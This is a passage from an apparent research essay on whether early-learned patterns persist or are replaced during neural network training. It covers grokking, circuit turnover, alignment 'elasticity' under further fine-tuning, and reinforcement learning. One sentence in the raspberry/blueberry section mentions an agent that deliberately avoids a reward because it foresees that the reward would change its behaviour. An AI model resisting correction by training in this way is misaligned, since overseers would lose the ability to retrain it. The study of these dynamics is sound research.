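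The model still retained traces of German. When the researchers retrained it on German, it reached 70 per cent accuracy in 14.3 per cent fewer steps than the French-only model. It also needed 12.8 per cent fewer steps than a model that had started with English, so the advantage came mostly from the earlier training on German. Swapping the lowest layers between models reduced the advantage more than swapping other layers.

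Plantinga and colleagues call this the entrenchment of low-level representations. They suggest that low layers resist change because all the higher layers depend on them. This fits the fourth premise, but the evidence is stronger for persistence than for resistance. Features learned from German may have survived because they were also useful for French. The model was essentially as good at French as one never trained on German, so there is no sign that the surviving features prevented it from learning better ones.

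More training on the first language did not always leave a stronger trace. Averaged over four language pairs, the trace was strongest after about 5,000 to 6,700 updates in the first language and weakened slightly with further training.

### An ability with a deadline

The most direct evidence that old patterns can block a new one comes from *The Kinetics of Training* (Dong, 2026), a preprint by a single independent researcher. Dong first trained small language models on ordinary text, withholding the examples they needed to learn to continue repeated sequences, an ability that relies on induction heads. Dong then added passages of repeated tokens, making up about half of the new mixture, and counted the training steps until the ability appeared.

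| Steps on ordinary text first | Further steps until the ability appeared |
|---|---|
| 0 | 506 |
| 600 | 1,108 |
| 1,200 | 1,115 |
| 3,600 | Did not appear within 4,400 |

Dong estimates the deadline at about 3,200 steps for a model with 70 million parameters. Validation loss fell smoothly from 5.46 to 1.63 during the waiting period, so a developer watching only the loss would have thought the run was healthy.

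Dong proposes that training on ordinary text gradually commits the attention heads to other uses. Attention became more concentrated as this training continued, and the degree of concentration correlated closely with the length of the delay. To test the explanation, Dong took six models that had passed the deadline and reset different weights. A head's query and key weights determine which tokens it attends to, and its value and output weights determine what information it passes on.

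| Weights reset | Models that then learned the ability |
|---|---|
| None | 0 of 6 |
| Query and key | 6 of 6 |
| Value and output | 0 of 6 |
| All attention weights | 6 of 6 |

This result supports the idea that committed attention patterns caused the block. In a further experiment, Dong left the old heads in place and added new ones. The ability could then appear within 200 to 500 steps, but only if Dong added heads in both of the layers that an induction circuit needs. This is the kind of test needed in the earlier discussion of capacity, since the missing ability appeared both when existing components became free and when the network got new ones.

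The deadline applied only to a given mixture of data. Both models trained on a mixture with 72 per cent or more repeated passages learned the ability without a reset, but neither of the two trained with 60 to 69 per cent did. "Unlearnable" here therefore means that the ability could not be learned from that mixture in the time allowed.

Dong's result fits the definition of entrenchment better than the general loss of plasticity does, because the resets identify which weights block later learning. But many of the preprint's comparisons involve only two to six runs. It tests models of up to 1.4 billion parameters but locates the deadline only at 70 million. For 160 million and 410 million parameters, it reports only that the deadline is later than 6,000 and 8,000 steps, respectively. Training also used far less text per step than ordinary pretraining, in which language models regularly form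 induction heads.

Dong also proves that a deadline must occur in a simplified model, though that model has a built-in gate that always identifies the current task correctly. The theory further assumed that heads become committed at a constant rate, but Dong withdrew this assumption because the rate fell about fifteenfold in the experiments as fewer heads remained uncommitted. This doesn't undermine the reset results, but it is a reason not to use the theory to predict deadlines in much larger models.

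### Fine-tuned models that return towards pretraining

Loss of plasticity makes new behaviour harder to learn, but new behaviour can also fail to last once learned. Alignment training, which aims to make a language model behave as its developers intend, usually uses much less data than pretraining. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) report that further fine-tuning tends to return models to their pretraining behaviour, a tendency they call elasticity.

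In one experiment, they saved each model at three points during fine-tuning. They then trained later versions on the answers of earlier ones, and earlier versions on the answers of later ones. Going back gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, across three models and three datasets. For Llama2-7B on one dataset, the loss was 0.159 going back and 0.202 going forward, but some differences were tiny, such as 0.1719 and 0.1721. All three saved versions had already had some fine-tuning, so the result directly shows only that it was easier to return to an earlier stage of fine-tuning than to move to a later one. The earlier versions' answers may also have been easier to predict.

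In another experiment, Ji and colleagues trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of safe answers or positive film reviews, then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite kind. Models given more of the initial training performed better at first but lost the behaviour it had taught them faster. The decline then slowed, which the researchers interpret as a sign that the models were already close to their pretraining behaviour. The initial decline was faster in larger models and in models with more pretraining.

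One theory treats a language model as a program that compresses several datasets at once. If training on a small amount of new data disturbs the model, its fit to each older dataset worsens in inverse proportion to that dataset's size. If the pretraining data are 10,000 times as large as the alignment data, the fit to the alignment data worsens about 10,000 times as much as the fit to the pretraining data.

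This analysis assumes the model fits all the datasets jointly. But in ordinary fine-tuning, the pretraining examples are absent, so the gradient contains no term for how well the model still fits them. Pretraining can affect the updates only through the weights it produced. The theory doesn't explain how a myopic update rule would give each old dataset an influence proportional to its size.

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, offer an explanation that does not require a special pull towards pretraining. They split the effect of a fine-tuning step into a driving force from the new data and a rebound force from the model's current predictions. In the simplest case, the rebound force on the probability of an aligned answer is

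−SA + (1 − S)B

where S is that probability. A and B measure how concentrated the model's predictions are within aligned and non-aligned answers. Each is 1 if there is a single possible continuation and 0.25 if there are four equally likely ones.

If S is 0.9 and both A and B are 0.25, the rebound force is −0.2, which pushes towards less aligned answers. If S is 0.1 instead, the force is +0.2, which pushes towards more aligned ones. The rebound therefore works in both directions, whether or not the model is moving towards its pretraining behaviour. It is stronger when predictions are concentrated: if S is 0.9 and A rises from 0.25 to 1, the force goes from −0.2 to −0.875.

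Fine-tuning reverses a behaviour only when the new data differ from what the model already does. If a model trains on text that matches its own predictions, the driving force exactly cancels the rebound.

Huang and colleagues also predict that alignment training has a lasting effect even after the behaviour has weakened, so the model should realign faster the second time. They observed this in experiments on safety, sentiment, and models that had become broadly misaligned after narrow fine-tuning. The speech models likewise relearned German faster. In these cases, the lasting effect is that a behaviour is easier to relearn, and this effect could come from fine-tuning as well as pretraining. The theory behind Huang and colleagues' prediction assumes that training on one example continues to affect the others in roughly the same relative way, which may not hold over long training.

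Models also do not always revert to their pretraining behaviour. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tested for reversion by training models further on 728 million tokens of harmless conversations. Their rates of misaligned answers stayed close to the levels at the end of post-training (the alignment and other training that follows pretraining). This counts against the idea that any further fine-tuning makes a model revert, but it does not directly contradict Ji and colleagues, who used data that opposed the desired behaviour. In the same experiments, adding text about AI behaviour to the pretraining data had effects that lasted through post-training, so some influence of pretraining persisted without reversion.

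### Fragility after long pretraining

Long pretraining can also make old abilities easier to damage. Springer and colleagues took versions of OLMo-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters, from different points in its pretraining and fine-tuned them to follow instructions. Before fine-tuning, the version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens was better than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion. Afterwards, it was about 3 per cent worse at following instructions and 2 per cent worse on a science question benchmark. The researchers call this catastrophic overtraining. They did not find it in a model with 7 billion parameters trained on up to 3 trillion tokens.

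The OLMo-1B versions came from a single run, so they also had different learning rates. Springer and colleagues therefore trained separate models of 15 million to 90 million parameters and lowered each one's learning rate to zero by the end of training. Adding random noise of a fixed size to the weights harmed models more the longer they had trained. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate had a similar effect.

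The linear network studied by Saxe and colleagues shows how this can happen. Learning a component of strength s lowers the squared error by s², but noise then disturbs that component too, which raises the loss by 2dγ²s, where d is the width of the network and γ² is the variance of the noise. If 2dγ² is 2, learning a component of strength 3 lowers the noisy network's loss by 9 and raises it by 6, a net reduction of 3. Learning a component of strength 1 lowers the loss by 1 and raises it by 2, so the noisy network does better without it, even though a network without noise would do better with both components.

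Overtraining can look like loss of plasticity when the model also does worse on the new task, as OLMo-1B did. But in another experiment, where OLMo-1B was fine-tuned to work with images, longer pretraining kept improving the new ability while some older abilities got worse. A model can therefore become more fragile without losing plasticity.

*(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (Rofin, Varre and Flammarion, 2026) attributes overtraining to lowering the learning rate during pretraining. In plain gradient descent, lowering the learning rate η from 0.001 to 0.0001 raises the 2/η limit on sharpness from 2,000 to 20,000. Language-model training may not reach this limit, but other researchers have found that sharpness rises when the learning rate falls. Fine-tuning then starts from a sharper region, and Rofin and colleagues argue that this makes the model learn new features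 more readily and forget old ones more.

On this account, an overtrained model has more plasticity. The scaling law's prediction of 1.8 trillion tokens for a billion-parameter model may therefore describe a different effect from the decline in OLMo-1B's performance after fine-tuning, which began near that point. This makes the match weaker evidence for the law. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues also kept the learning rate constant after its initial rise, so a falling learning rate can't explain their results.

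*Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) supports the idea that the pretraining learning rate affects later training. The fine-tuning learning rate also matters. Rofin and colleagues fine-tuned four models of about a billion parameters and compared them at the same fine-tuning loss. Models fine-tuned with lower learning rates kept more of their general abilities, and their internal representations changed less. Larger steps changed the representations roughly in proportion to step size, but reduced the loss less than proportionally. Low learning rates would presumably preserve unwanted shortcuts too, so a pattern may survive fine-tuning simply because the steps were small.

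## When and why early patterns are replaced

Some early patterns disappear if training continues long enough, and these cases are the strongest evidence against entrenchment. A full account must explain what erodes a pattern that no longer helps, and how a better pattern can replace one that still helps.

### What happens to an unused pattern

SGD has no step that deletes unused patterns. If a pattern stops affecting the network's outputs on the training data, the gradient for its weights is zero in every batch, so even the noise from random batches doesn't change them.

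Belrose and Scherlis (2024), in *Understanding Gradient Descent Through the Training Jacobian*, measured how much of a network's starting state survives training. They trained a small classifier of handwritten digits with 4,810 weights and calculated how a small change to its initial weights would alter the final ones. In about 3,000 directions (each a combination of weights), training preserved the change almost exactly. It magnified changes in roughly 500 other directions and shrank them in about 750.

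Moving the weights along the preserved directions had virtually no effect on the network's predictions for ordinary test images. On images of random noise, it had about as much effect as moving them along other directions. The preserved values were random starting weights, not learned patterns, but a learned pattern that came to have no effect on predictions for the training data would also be preserved. It could go unnoticed in ordinary tests and still influence the response to unusual inputs. A network trained on random noise had very few preserved directions, so more varied training data would presumably leave fewer directions untouched.

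Weight decay erodes unused patterns. In a common version, each step multiplies every weight by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ is the strength of the decay. With η = 0.001 and λ = 0.1, an unused weight halves about every 6,900 steps, so little of it remains after a long training run. But with the same λ, a fine-tuning run of 1,000 steps at η = 0.00001 shrinks the weight by only 0.1 per cent. An unused pattern that would vanish during pretraining can therefore survive fine-tuning almost intact.

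New learning can also damage an old pattern by changing the layers that supply its input. If a detector responds to a feature along one direction in a layer's activity, and new learning rotates that feature by 60 degrees, the detector receives only half the signal. The gradient doesn't prevent this when the old pattern is irrelevant to the current data. This kind of interference is probably why the speech model lost its ability in German within 4,000 updates on French.

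Batch noise matters more for patterns that are redundant but still active. Random steps may weaken such a pattern, and if another pattern covers the same examples, restoring the first one would do little to reduce the loss.

### Grokking in modular addition

In grokking, training replaces a pattern that still fits the training data perfectly. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) describes Power and colleagues' discovery that a network can memorise its training examples, do badly on unseen ones for a long time, and then reach perfect accuracy on both.

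The standard example is modular addition. With a modulus of 113, sums wrap around at 113, so 100 plus 20 is 7. The network trains on only some of the 12,769 ordered pairs of numbers.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out the algorithm that small transformers eventually learn for this task. It represents numbers as positions on a circle and adds them by rotation. In the simplest version, each unit is worth 360/113 degrees, so 100 becomes about 318.6 degrees and 20 becomes about 63.7. Their sum, 382.3 degrees, is the same position as 22.3 degrees, the angle for 7, so the wrapping needs no separate rule.

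Nanda and colleagues divided training into three phases. The network first memorises the training examples. It then gradually builds the general rotation circuit while memorisation still supplies many of its answers. Finally, in a clean-up phase, training removes the memorising components. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, a 2025 paper, describes how the researchers separated the two strategies by disabling the rotation circuit's components and measuring how well memorisation worked alone.

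According to *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), the sudden improvement on unseen examples comes during clean-up, when the network loses its memorised answers. The rotation circuit that replaces them has largely formed by then, but noise from the memorised answers has obscured its output.

More training on the same data removed the memorisation, but a developer who stopped before clean-up would have had a strong case for calling it entrenched. It had formed early, the network depended on it, and the same architecture could have used a solution that worked on unseen examples. The rotation circuit also grew after the network had fitted the training examples, which is a problem for the third premise if it means that a good fit leaves no useful signal for rival patterns.

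### Circuit efficiency

Varma and colleagues attribute the replacement to efficiency. A circuit is more efficient if it produces a larger output for the same weight norm (the overall size of its weights). Cross-entropy loss falls as the output for the correct answer grows, while weight decay penalises large weights. If the general circuit can produce the same output with smaller weights, training can lower the sum of the loss and the penalty by strengthening that circuit and weakening memorisation.

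Suppose two pathways have outputs a and b, which must add up to 1, and the first incurs four times the weight penalty for the same output. If each output is a single weight, the total penalty is

4a² + b²

The total penalty is lowest at a = 0.2 and b = 0.8, so the more heavily penalized pathway still produces a fifth of the output. Using both pathways gives a smaller total penalty than using only the second, because the penalty on a very small weight is negligible.

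If each output is instead the product of two weights, the lowest penalty for a given pair of outputs is

4|a| + |b|

Moving any part of the output from the first pathway to the second now lowers the penalty, so the first pathway ends up contributing nothing. Varma and colleagues prove that both complete and partial replacement can occur at the lowest possible loss in their model, depending on how a circuit's output grows with the size of its weights.

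The second case also illustrates why grokking takes so long. Let a = u² and b = p², so that each pathway has two equal weights, and suppose that both pathways respond equally fast to the remaining error r. With λ as the strength of weight decay, the weights follow

du/dt = u(r − 4λ) and dp/dt = p(r − λ)

The error affects both pathways equally, so it cancels out of the ratio b/a, which grows in proportion to e^(6λt). If λ is 0.01 and the more efficient pathway starts with one ten-thousandth of the other's output, its share changes as follows.

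| Time | Cheaper pathway's share of the output |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% |
| 100 | 3.9% |
| 150 | 45% |
| 200 | 94% |
| 250 | 99.7% |

The pathway that decay favours grows steadily relative to its rival, but the network's behaviour changes mostly between times 100 and 200. In this model, an early lead for the rival only delays the handover. Making that lead a hundred times larger would move the halfway point from about time 154 to time 230. Dividing the decay strength λ by ten makes every stage take ten times as long, and without decay the ratio between the pathways never changes.

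### Reversing the replacement

If efficiency decides which circuit survives, the amount of training data should matter, because memorising another example takes extra weight norm while a general circuit handles it without any. Varma and colleagues confirmed this by measuring transformers that had learned only one of the two solutions, using random labels to get pure memorisation. Memorising more examples required larger weights for the same output, while the general circuit's weights did not depend on the size of the dataset. Efficiency also varied considerably with the random seed.

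This implies a critical dataset size, below which memorisation is the more efficient solution. Varma and colleagues therefore predicted that a network could "ungrok", or go back from generalising to memorising. They trained networks on the full dataset until they generalised perfectly, then continued training on a small subset. When the subset was below the critical size, accuracy on unseen pairs fell almost to zero. The drop occurred at the same dataset size for every strength of weight decay they tried, as they had predicted.

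Ungrokking is better evidence against entrenchment than grokking alone. In ordinary grokking, the general circuit both forms later and is more efficient, so either property could explain why it replaces the earlier one. In ungrokking, the general circuit is already established and is still replaced. At least in this task, the final solution depended on which circuit was more efficient for the current data, not on which came first. The circuit that remained could also perform worse on unseen examples.

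Near the critical size, neither circuit has a clear advantage. Of 200 runs with 1,500 to 2,050 training examples, at least six ended with intermediate accuracy on unseen pairs, including one at 83 per cent. Many others stayed at intermediate accuracy for millions of passes through the data before generalising fully. Varma and colleagues suspect that training moved through a series of increasingly efficient circuits, each slower to learn than the last.

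Modular addition may be unusual in having an inefficient solution that is learned quickly and an efficient one that is learned slowly, with little in between. A language model needs many circuits for different parts of its task, and these vary widely in efficiency and in how quickly they are learned. It may replace patterns one by one, without a noticeable sudden change in the loss.

### Replacement without weight decay

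Weight decay can't be the whole explanation, because grokking sometimes happens without it. Varma and colleagues call this the biggest limitation of their theory, though they note that grokking without weight decay is slower and often much harder to produce. They suggest that gradient descent alone has a similar but weaker preference for efficient circuits.

Soudry and colleagues found that training drifts towards maximum-margin solutions. This makes the idea plausible, since an efficient circuit is roughly one that produces large margins for the size of its weights. The drift slows as the loss falls, which could explain why grokking takes longer without weight decay. But the proof covers linear classifiers, so it does not establish that the same drift replaces circuits in a transformer.

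Some explanations of grokking rely on instability. Thilak and colleagues connected it to "slingshots", which are spikes in the loss during training with adaptive optimisers. A spike could disrupt memorisation and move the network to a region where the general circuit has an advantage. But slingshots can't be necessary, since most of the networks that Varma and colleagues trained had none.

*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) gives a more recent account of where the general circuit comes from. It studies two-layer networks and attributes the emergence of their circular features to a "lottery ticket" mechanism. Explanations of this kind hold that some parts of a randomly initialised network happen to start in a good position to grow. This helps explain how a rival pattern starts to form before memorisation has gone, but its growth does not by itself remove the older pattern.

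### In-context learning that fades

Training can also replace a flexible early strategy with memorisation. In-context learning is the ability to perform a new task from examples in the input, without changing the weights. *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Singh, Chan and colleagues, 2023) found that this ability can emerge and then fade while the training loss keeps falling.

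The transformers read eight labelled handwritten characters and had to label a ninth. Three of the eight belonged to the same class as the ninth, so the network could solve the task by finding a match and copying its label. Labels also stayed the same throughout training, so the network could instead solve the task by memorising the label for each of 1,600 classes.

To test for in-context learning, the researchers randomly assigned the labels 0 and 1 to the characters in each test input, so memorised labels were useless. Accuracy rose well above the 50 per cent expected from guessing, but later declined as the network came to rely on memorised labels. Most experiments lasted 50 million steps. An earlier study with the same settings had stopped after 500,000 steps, before in-context learning reached its peak, so in-context learning had appeared permanent.

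Making the network deeper had no consistent effect. In-context learning faded more slowly in wider networks, perhaps because the two strategies interfered less. To check whether extra width simply improved in-context learning, Singh and colleagues trained networks on data that required in-context learning, and found no consistent benefit from width. Having more classes to memorise also slowed the fading.

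Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, seemed to prevent in-context learning from fading for as long as the experiments ran, but left little or no memorisation. It helped when applied to other layers, where networks are thought to store memorised information, but not when applied only to the attention layers. Varma and colleagues suggest that in-context learning is the more efficient circuit here, so weight decay preserves it for the same reason that it favours the general circuit in grokking.

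The later strategy had a lower training loss, but the earlier one could handle new labels, so whether training improved the network depends on the measure. The result is evidence against the persistence of early patterns, but it does not show that training removes the ones a developer would want removed.

### Rivals with shared parts

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, examined the same change inside two-layer, attention-only transformers. Each input had two labelled characters, and there were 12,800 classes to learn. The strategy that replaced in-context learning was a hybrid in which the network used memorised associations to decide which of the two labels in the input was correct, and then copied that label.

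Both strategies used almost the same second layer, which attended to a label and copied it. The change was mainly in the first layer. Its heads at first carried information from each character to the label after it, as an induction circuit requires, but later attended mostly to the current token's own position.

One experiment combined weights from different points in training. Putting the final second layer into earlier versions of the network barely changed behaviour, except in versions from the very beginning. Fixing the first layer partway through training stopped the balance between the two strategies from changing. Behaviour could therefore change a lot without training dismantling the whole early circuit.

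The shared layer also helped in-context learning to emerge. Networks trained on data that only in-context learning could solve plateaued for a long time. In-context learning developed quickly if the researchers supplied the second layer from a network that had finished ordinary training. Second layers from networks trained only on the hybrid strategy also helped, but only if they were taken after between about 10 million and 32 million training sequences. Later ones had presumably become too specialised.

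Order still mattered, because networks that had already fully learned the hybrid strategy never developed in-context learning when they moved to the ordinary training data. But ordinary training eventually leads to the hybrid strategy too, so this would count as entrenchment if measured by performance with new labels, though not if measured by training loss.

The researchers summarised these interactions in a small mathematical model, whose loss has the form

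(E₁ + μ) × E₂ + αC

Here E₁ is the error of in-context learning, E₂ is the error of the hybrid strategy, and C measures how much their separate parts conflict. μ sets the strength of the built-in disadvantage for in-context learning, and α sets the strength of the conflict. If μ is zero, the first term falls to zero once the network does in-context learning perfectly, so learning the hybrid strategy would not reduce the loss further. If μ is 0.1, the first term is still 0.1 × E₂ at that point, so training continues to improve the hybrid strategy, and the conflict term then causes the network to lose in-context learning.

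The researchers used the model to find a way to make in-context learning last. In the original data, the matching character was a different drawing from the same class as the character to be labelled. Replacing it with an exact copy made matching easier, and in-context learning persisted. It also showed no sign of fading in a larger, 12-layer network, although fading takes much longer at that size. As with perfect and imperfect shortcuts, whether a rival could develop depended on whether the early pattern still had a small disadvantage.

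### Turnover in language models

Language models also reorganise their circuits after learning a skill. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) tracked induction heads in three public models with about a billion active parameters each. The tests used sequences of random tokens in which a token appeared twice, and the correct prediction after its second appearance was the token that had followed its first. Selectivity measured how much more attention a head gave to the position of that token than to other positions.

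Some of the strongest early heads almost completely lost this selectivity. The table includes heads from OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model, and from Pythia 1B.

| Head | Selectivity when the circuit first appeared | Selectivity at the end |
|---|---|---|
| OLMoE, layer 7, head 15 | 165× | 3× |
| OLMoE, layer 6, head 1 | 156× | 1× |
| OLMoE, layer 9, head 8 | 25× | 165× |
| Pythia, layer 7, head 0 | Not detected | 113× |
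| Pythia, layer 4, head 4 | 172× | 182× |

In each model, only about a third of the heads in either the early or the final circuit were in both. In the third model, OLMo 1B, the overlap was low because the circuit gained new heads, not because it lost old ones.

A head can lose its selectivity and still be useful. Removing the OLMoE head whose selectivity fell from 156× to 1× still reduced accuracy by 3.1 percentage points at the end of training. The head had switched to finding earlier copies of the current token, which is another step in induction. Three of Pythia's early induction heads instead turned into attention sinks, which mostly attend to the first token. Removing them reduced accuracy by 10.2 points early in training but did not reduce it at the end.

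Xu concludes that the ability to perform induction is stable while the heads that perform it change. The accuracy figures support only part of this. Early in training, removing a few heads lowered accuracy by about 10 points, so accuracy must have been at least about 10 per cent, but by the end it was only 4 to 5 per cent. The models could still do the task to some extent, but they evidently did it less well on random tokens than before. Each model also had only one training run, so what happened to individual heads may be partly due to chance.

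The evidence for a stable ability is stronger in grammar. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) studied how models choose between "is" and "are" after phrases such as "the keys to the cabinet". Pythia 1B learned this within the first 2 per cent of training. Its accuracy fell from 99.0 per cent at step 2,000 to 94.8 per cent at step 143,000, but its average preference for the correct verb grew slightly.

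Early in training, two attention heads in layer 15 carried the information about whether the subject was singular or plural. By step 18,000, a head in layer 13 had become the most important, and it remained so until the end of training. During the transition, many of the neurons involved sent information through both the old and new routes, and later mainly through the new one.

The neurons that processed the subject changed less than the heads. Yao and colleagues ranked the neurons by importance and counted how many were needed to account for at least half of the effect on the verb. At step 18,000, 21 neurons were enough. All 21 were in the 42-neuron group from step 8,000, and 18 were in the final group. Much of the early circuit therefore survived, although the route to the verb had changed. In ten smaller models trained with different seeds, the three most important heads at the end were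 never the same three as at step 2,000.

Accuracy was slightly lower with the later agreement route, and these results do not show that it was better in any other way. The researchers do not explain the change. The network may have drifted between routes that work about equally well, or the change may have been a side effect of learning something else. Still, the change is evidence against the idea that an early component must stay in place once the network depends on it.

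Whether turnover counts against entrenchment depends on what is supposed to persist. A model that moves a poor rule to different heads still follows that rule. The agreement circuit is, however, a clear counterexample to the idea that established components are too hard to replace. Fading in-context learning is the opposite case, because the behaviour changed while much of the circuit stayed. An interpretability researcher who tracks only behaviour, or only individual heads, could therefore reach the wrong conclusion about what has lasted.

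### Whether there is a downhill path

A better circuit can replace an early one only if training can reach it. Contributors to the Alignment Forum disagree about whether a path of continuously decreasing loss usually leads from a collection of shallow circuits to a general one. The forum's essay on path dependence presents arguments for both sides: large networks have many low-loss routes, but circuits whose parts are useless alone are difficult to build.

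The two-pathway example can illustrate either view. When each output is a product of two weights, the penalty for moving a share b to the cheaper pathway is 4 − 3b, which falls steadily from 4 to 1. There is a downhill path all the way. If each output is instead a product of three weights, the lowest penalty is

4(1 − b)^(2/3) + b^(2/3)

This value rises from 4 to about 4.02 as the more efficient pathway's share grows from zero to 1.5 per cent, and only then falls towards 1. That small increase separates the network from a much better solution. Batch noise might carry the network past it, as might other training that happens to strengthen the more efficient pathway. Otherwise, small steps that always lower the value would leave the less efficient pathway in place.

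Grokking is evidence that a path to a general circuit can exist even from memorisation, which has little in common with it. The rotation circuit formed gradually while memorisation was still active, so the network did not have to lose one solution before forming the other. The mixed routing in Pythia 1B is similar evidence from a language model. In experiments by Singh and colleagues, sharing the second layer also reduced how much the network had to rebuild.

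Researchers notice successful replacements more easily than failed ones, because a circuit that never forms leaves nothing to find. For example, after long training on ordinary text, some of Dong's language models did not develop induction in the time allowed. For a large parity problem, the slope towards the solution may be too small to follow in any realistic training run. So the fact that a path exists in modular addition is weak evidence about tasks whose partial solutions bring no benefit. The steepness of a path also matters, because a developer who stops training halfway down still gets the early pattern.

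### Conditions that favour replacement

An early pattern is most likely to be replaced when a competing pattern could improve on it, for example by correcting errors on some training examples, raising low confidence in correct predictions, or reducing a large weight penalty. Large and varied datasets make replacement more likely because they contain more exceptions to shallow rules and are harder to memorise. Ordinary pretraining of language models usually leaves this kind of room for improvement, but fine-tuning on a narrow dataset that the model already fits often does not.

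The rival pattern must also be able to grow from a weak version. It is more likely to succeed if the weak version already helps, if it can reuse parts of the early circuit, or if the network has spare components that can develop while the old ones remain in use. An early pattern is harder to replace if it occupies all the components a rival needs than if it merely accounts for much of the network's activity.

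Finally, training has to continue long enough, with large enough steps. The form of weight decay described above shrinks weights at each step in proportion to the learning rate, so lowering the learning rate towards zero also stops the removal of unused patterns. A pattern that would have disappeared with more training can then remain in the finished model.

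## Self-reinforcement in reinforcement learning

Replacing an early pattern usually depends on examples that the pattern gets wrong. In supervised training, a fixed dataset keeps supplying these examples whatever the network does. In reinforcement learning, the network acts, receives a number called the reward, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that received an above-average reward. Its behaviour therefore determines what it learns from. Behaviour it never tries can change only indirectly, when updates to other behaviour alter weights that both depend on.

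### The policy gradient

A policy is a rule for choosing actions, here a network that gives each option i a score θᵢ. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

πᵢ = e^θᵢ / Σⱼ e^θⱼ

If option i earns reward rᵢ, the average reward is J = Σⱼ πⱼrⱼ. Raising θᵢ raises the probability of option i at the rate πᵢ(1 − πᵢ) and lowers that of every other option j at the rate πᵢπⱼ. The slope of the average reward is therefore

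∂J/∂θᵢ = πᵢ(1 − πᵢ)rᵢ − Σ_{j≠i} πᵢπⱼrⱼ = πᵢ(rᵢ − J)

The expected update for a strategy is its probability times the difference between its reward and the average reward. Suppose a policy has two strategies that always work and one that never does, and its average reward is 0.8.

| Strategy | Probability | Reward | Expected update to score | Probability after one step | Probability once errors fall to 1% |
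|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common, correct | 0.6 | 1 | +0.12 | 0.641 | 0.90 |
| Rare, correct | 0.2 | 1 | +0.04 | 0.197 | 0.09 |
| Wrong | 0.2 | 0 | −0.16 | 0.162 | 0.01 |

The common correct strategy gains three times as much as the rare one. The rare strategy's score rises, but its probability falls, because the common strategy's score rises faster. (The fifth column assumes a learning rate of 1, and the last assumes very small steps.)

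Losing the rare strategy does not reduce the reward here, so the common one is not entrenched. If the common strategy worked only 80 per cent of the time, its first update would still be slightly larger than the rare strategy's (0.072 compared with 0.064). But as the wrong strategy disappeared, the average reward would rise above 0.8, and the common strategy's score would begin to fall. Under the exact expected update, the rare strategy would eventually replace it. Real training estimates the update from a limited number of attempts, so a strategy can become too rare to recover in the time available.

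### The raspberry and the blueberry

Suppose an agent has learned to walk to raspberries, which earn a reward of 1. It then enters a maze that contains both a raspberry and a blueberry worth 100. If it always goes to the raspberry, the blueberry's reward never enters an update, and the agent keeps going to the raspberry however long training lasts. In some versions of this thought experiment, the agent deliberately avoids the blueberry because it foresees that the blueberry would change its behaviour, but the version described here does not require foresight.

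A softmax policy never gives an option a probability of exactly zero, but how soon the habit changes depends heavily on how often the agent visits the blueberry. If it does so once in 100 attempts, the expected update to the blueberry's score is about +0.98, and the habit soon changes. If it does so once in a million attempts, the expected update is only about +0.0001. Even that average comes from very rare visits, and the agent has a 99 per cent chance of not reaching the blueberry in 10,000 attempts.

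Random exploration breaks the habit if the blueberry is close, but works much less well if the agent has to make many unusual choices in a row. Suppose the agent picks a random turn 10 per cent of the time, and the route to the blueberry has ten two-way junctions where its habit is to turn the other way. It has a 5 per cent chance of turning correctly at each junction, so its chance of reaching the blueberry is about one in ten trillion.

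A bonus for visiting unfamiliar places works better, because it rewards the early turns before the agent has found the blueberry. Trainers can also start some attempts near the blueberry or provide demonstrations, if the learning algorithm can use another agent's experience. An agent that plans with a learned model of the maze might go to the blueberry without such help, but only if the model predicts a high reward for a fruit the agent has never reached.

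### How language models narrow their strategies

Developers often train language models using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks each final answer and gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. GRPO, a common version, samples a group of answers to each problem from the model and compares each answer's reward with the group's average, so a group provides no signal if all its answers are wrong. A solution that the model produces with a probability of one in a thousand appears in fewer than 1 per cent of groups of eight.

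In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) pretrained language models from scratch, so they knew which kinds of solution the models had seen. The data included worked maths problems in three recognisable formats, two in code and one in ordinary language. Reinforcement learning on school maths problems then moved each model towards a single format. In a model with 150 million parameters, this happened within the first pass through the problems, when accuracy also rose fastest.

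The format a model used most at first did not always become dominant. One model initially wrote 62 per cent of its answers in the code format of a dataset called OpenMathInstruct1 and 28 per cent in that of another, TinyGSM. It later switched to TinyGSM's format, which usually gave the small models their best accuracy. This can happen because the update formula compares each option's accuracy with the average. For example, if the common format were right 10 per cent of the time, the rarer one 30 per cent and all other answers never, the average would be about 15 per cent, so the update would lower the common format's score and raise the rarer one's.

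The formula does not explain the result of doubling the amount of OpenMathInstruct1 in pretraining. The initial mix of formats was similar and TinyGSM answers were still more accurate, but the model ended up answering in the OpenMathInstruct1 format, with lower final accuracy than the first model. Accuracy within a format also changes during training, so the extra pretraining may have helped OpenMathInstruct1 answers improve faster. This case comes close to entrenchment, since a pattern from pretraining displaced a better one the model was already using.

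Larger models converged on different formats. A model with a billion parameters shifted to ordinary language, although this was initially its rarest format and was less accurate than TinyGSM. Its final accuracy was higher than the small model's with the same pretraining. An early lead in frequency or accuracy therefore did not reliably determine which format became dominant.

### Higher accuracy, fewer solvable problems

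To measure what a model can still do occasionally, researchers use pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is right. Accuracy (pass@1) can rise while pass@k falls. Suppose a model solves one problem in 60 per cent of attempts and another in 5 per cent. Its average accuracy is 32.5 per cent and its average pass@64 is about 98 per cent. If training makes it always solve the first problem and never the second, average accuracy rises to 50 per cent and average pass@64 falls to 50 per cent.

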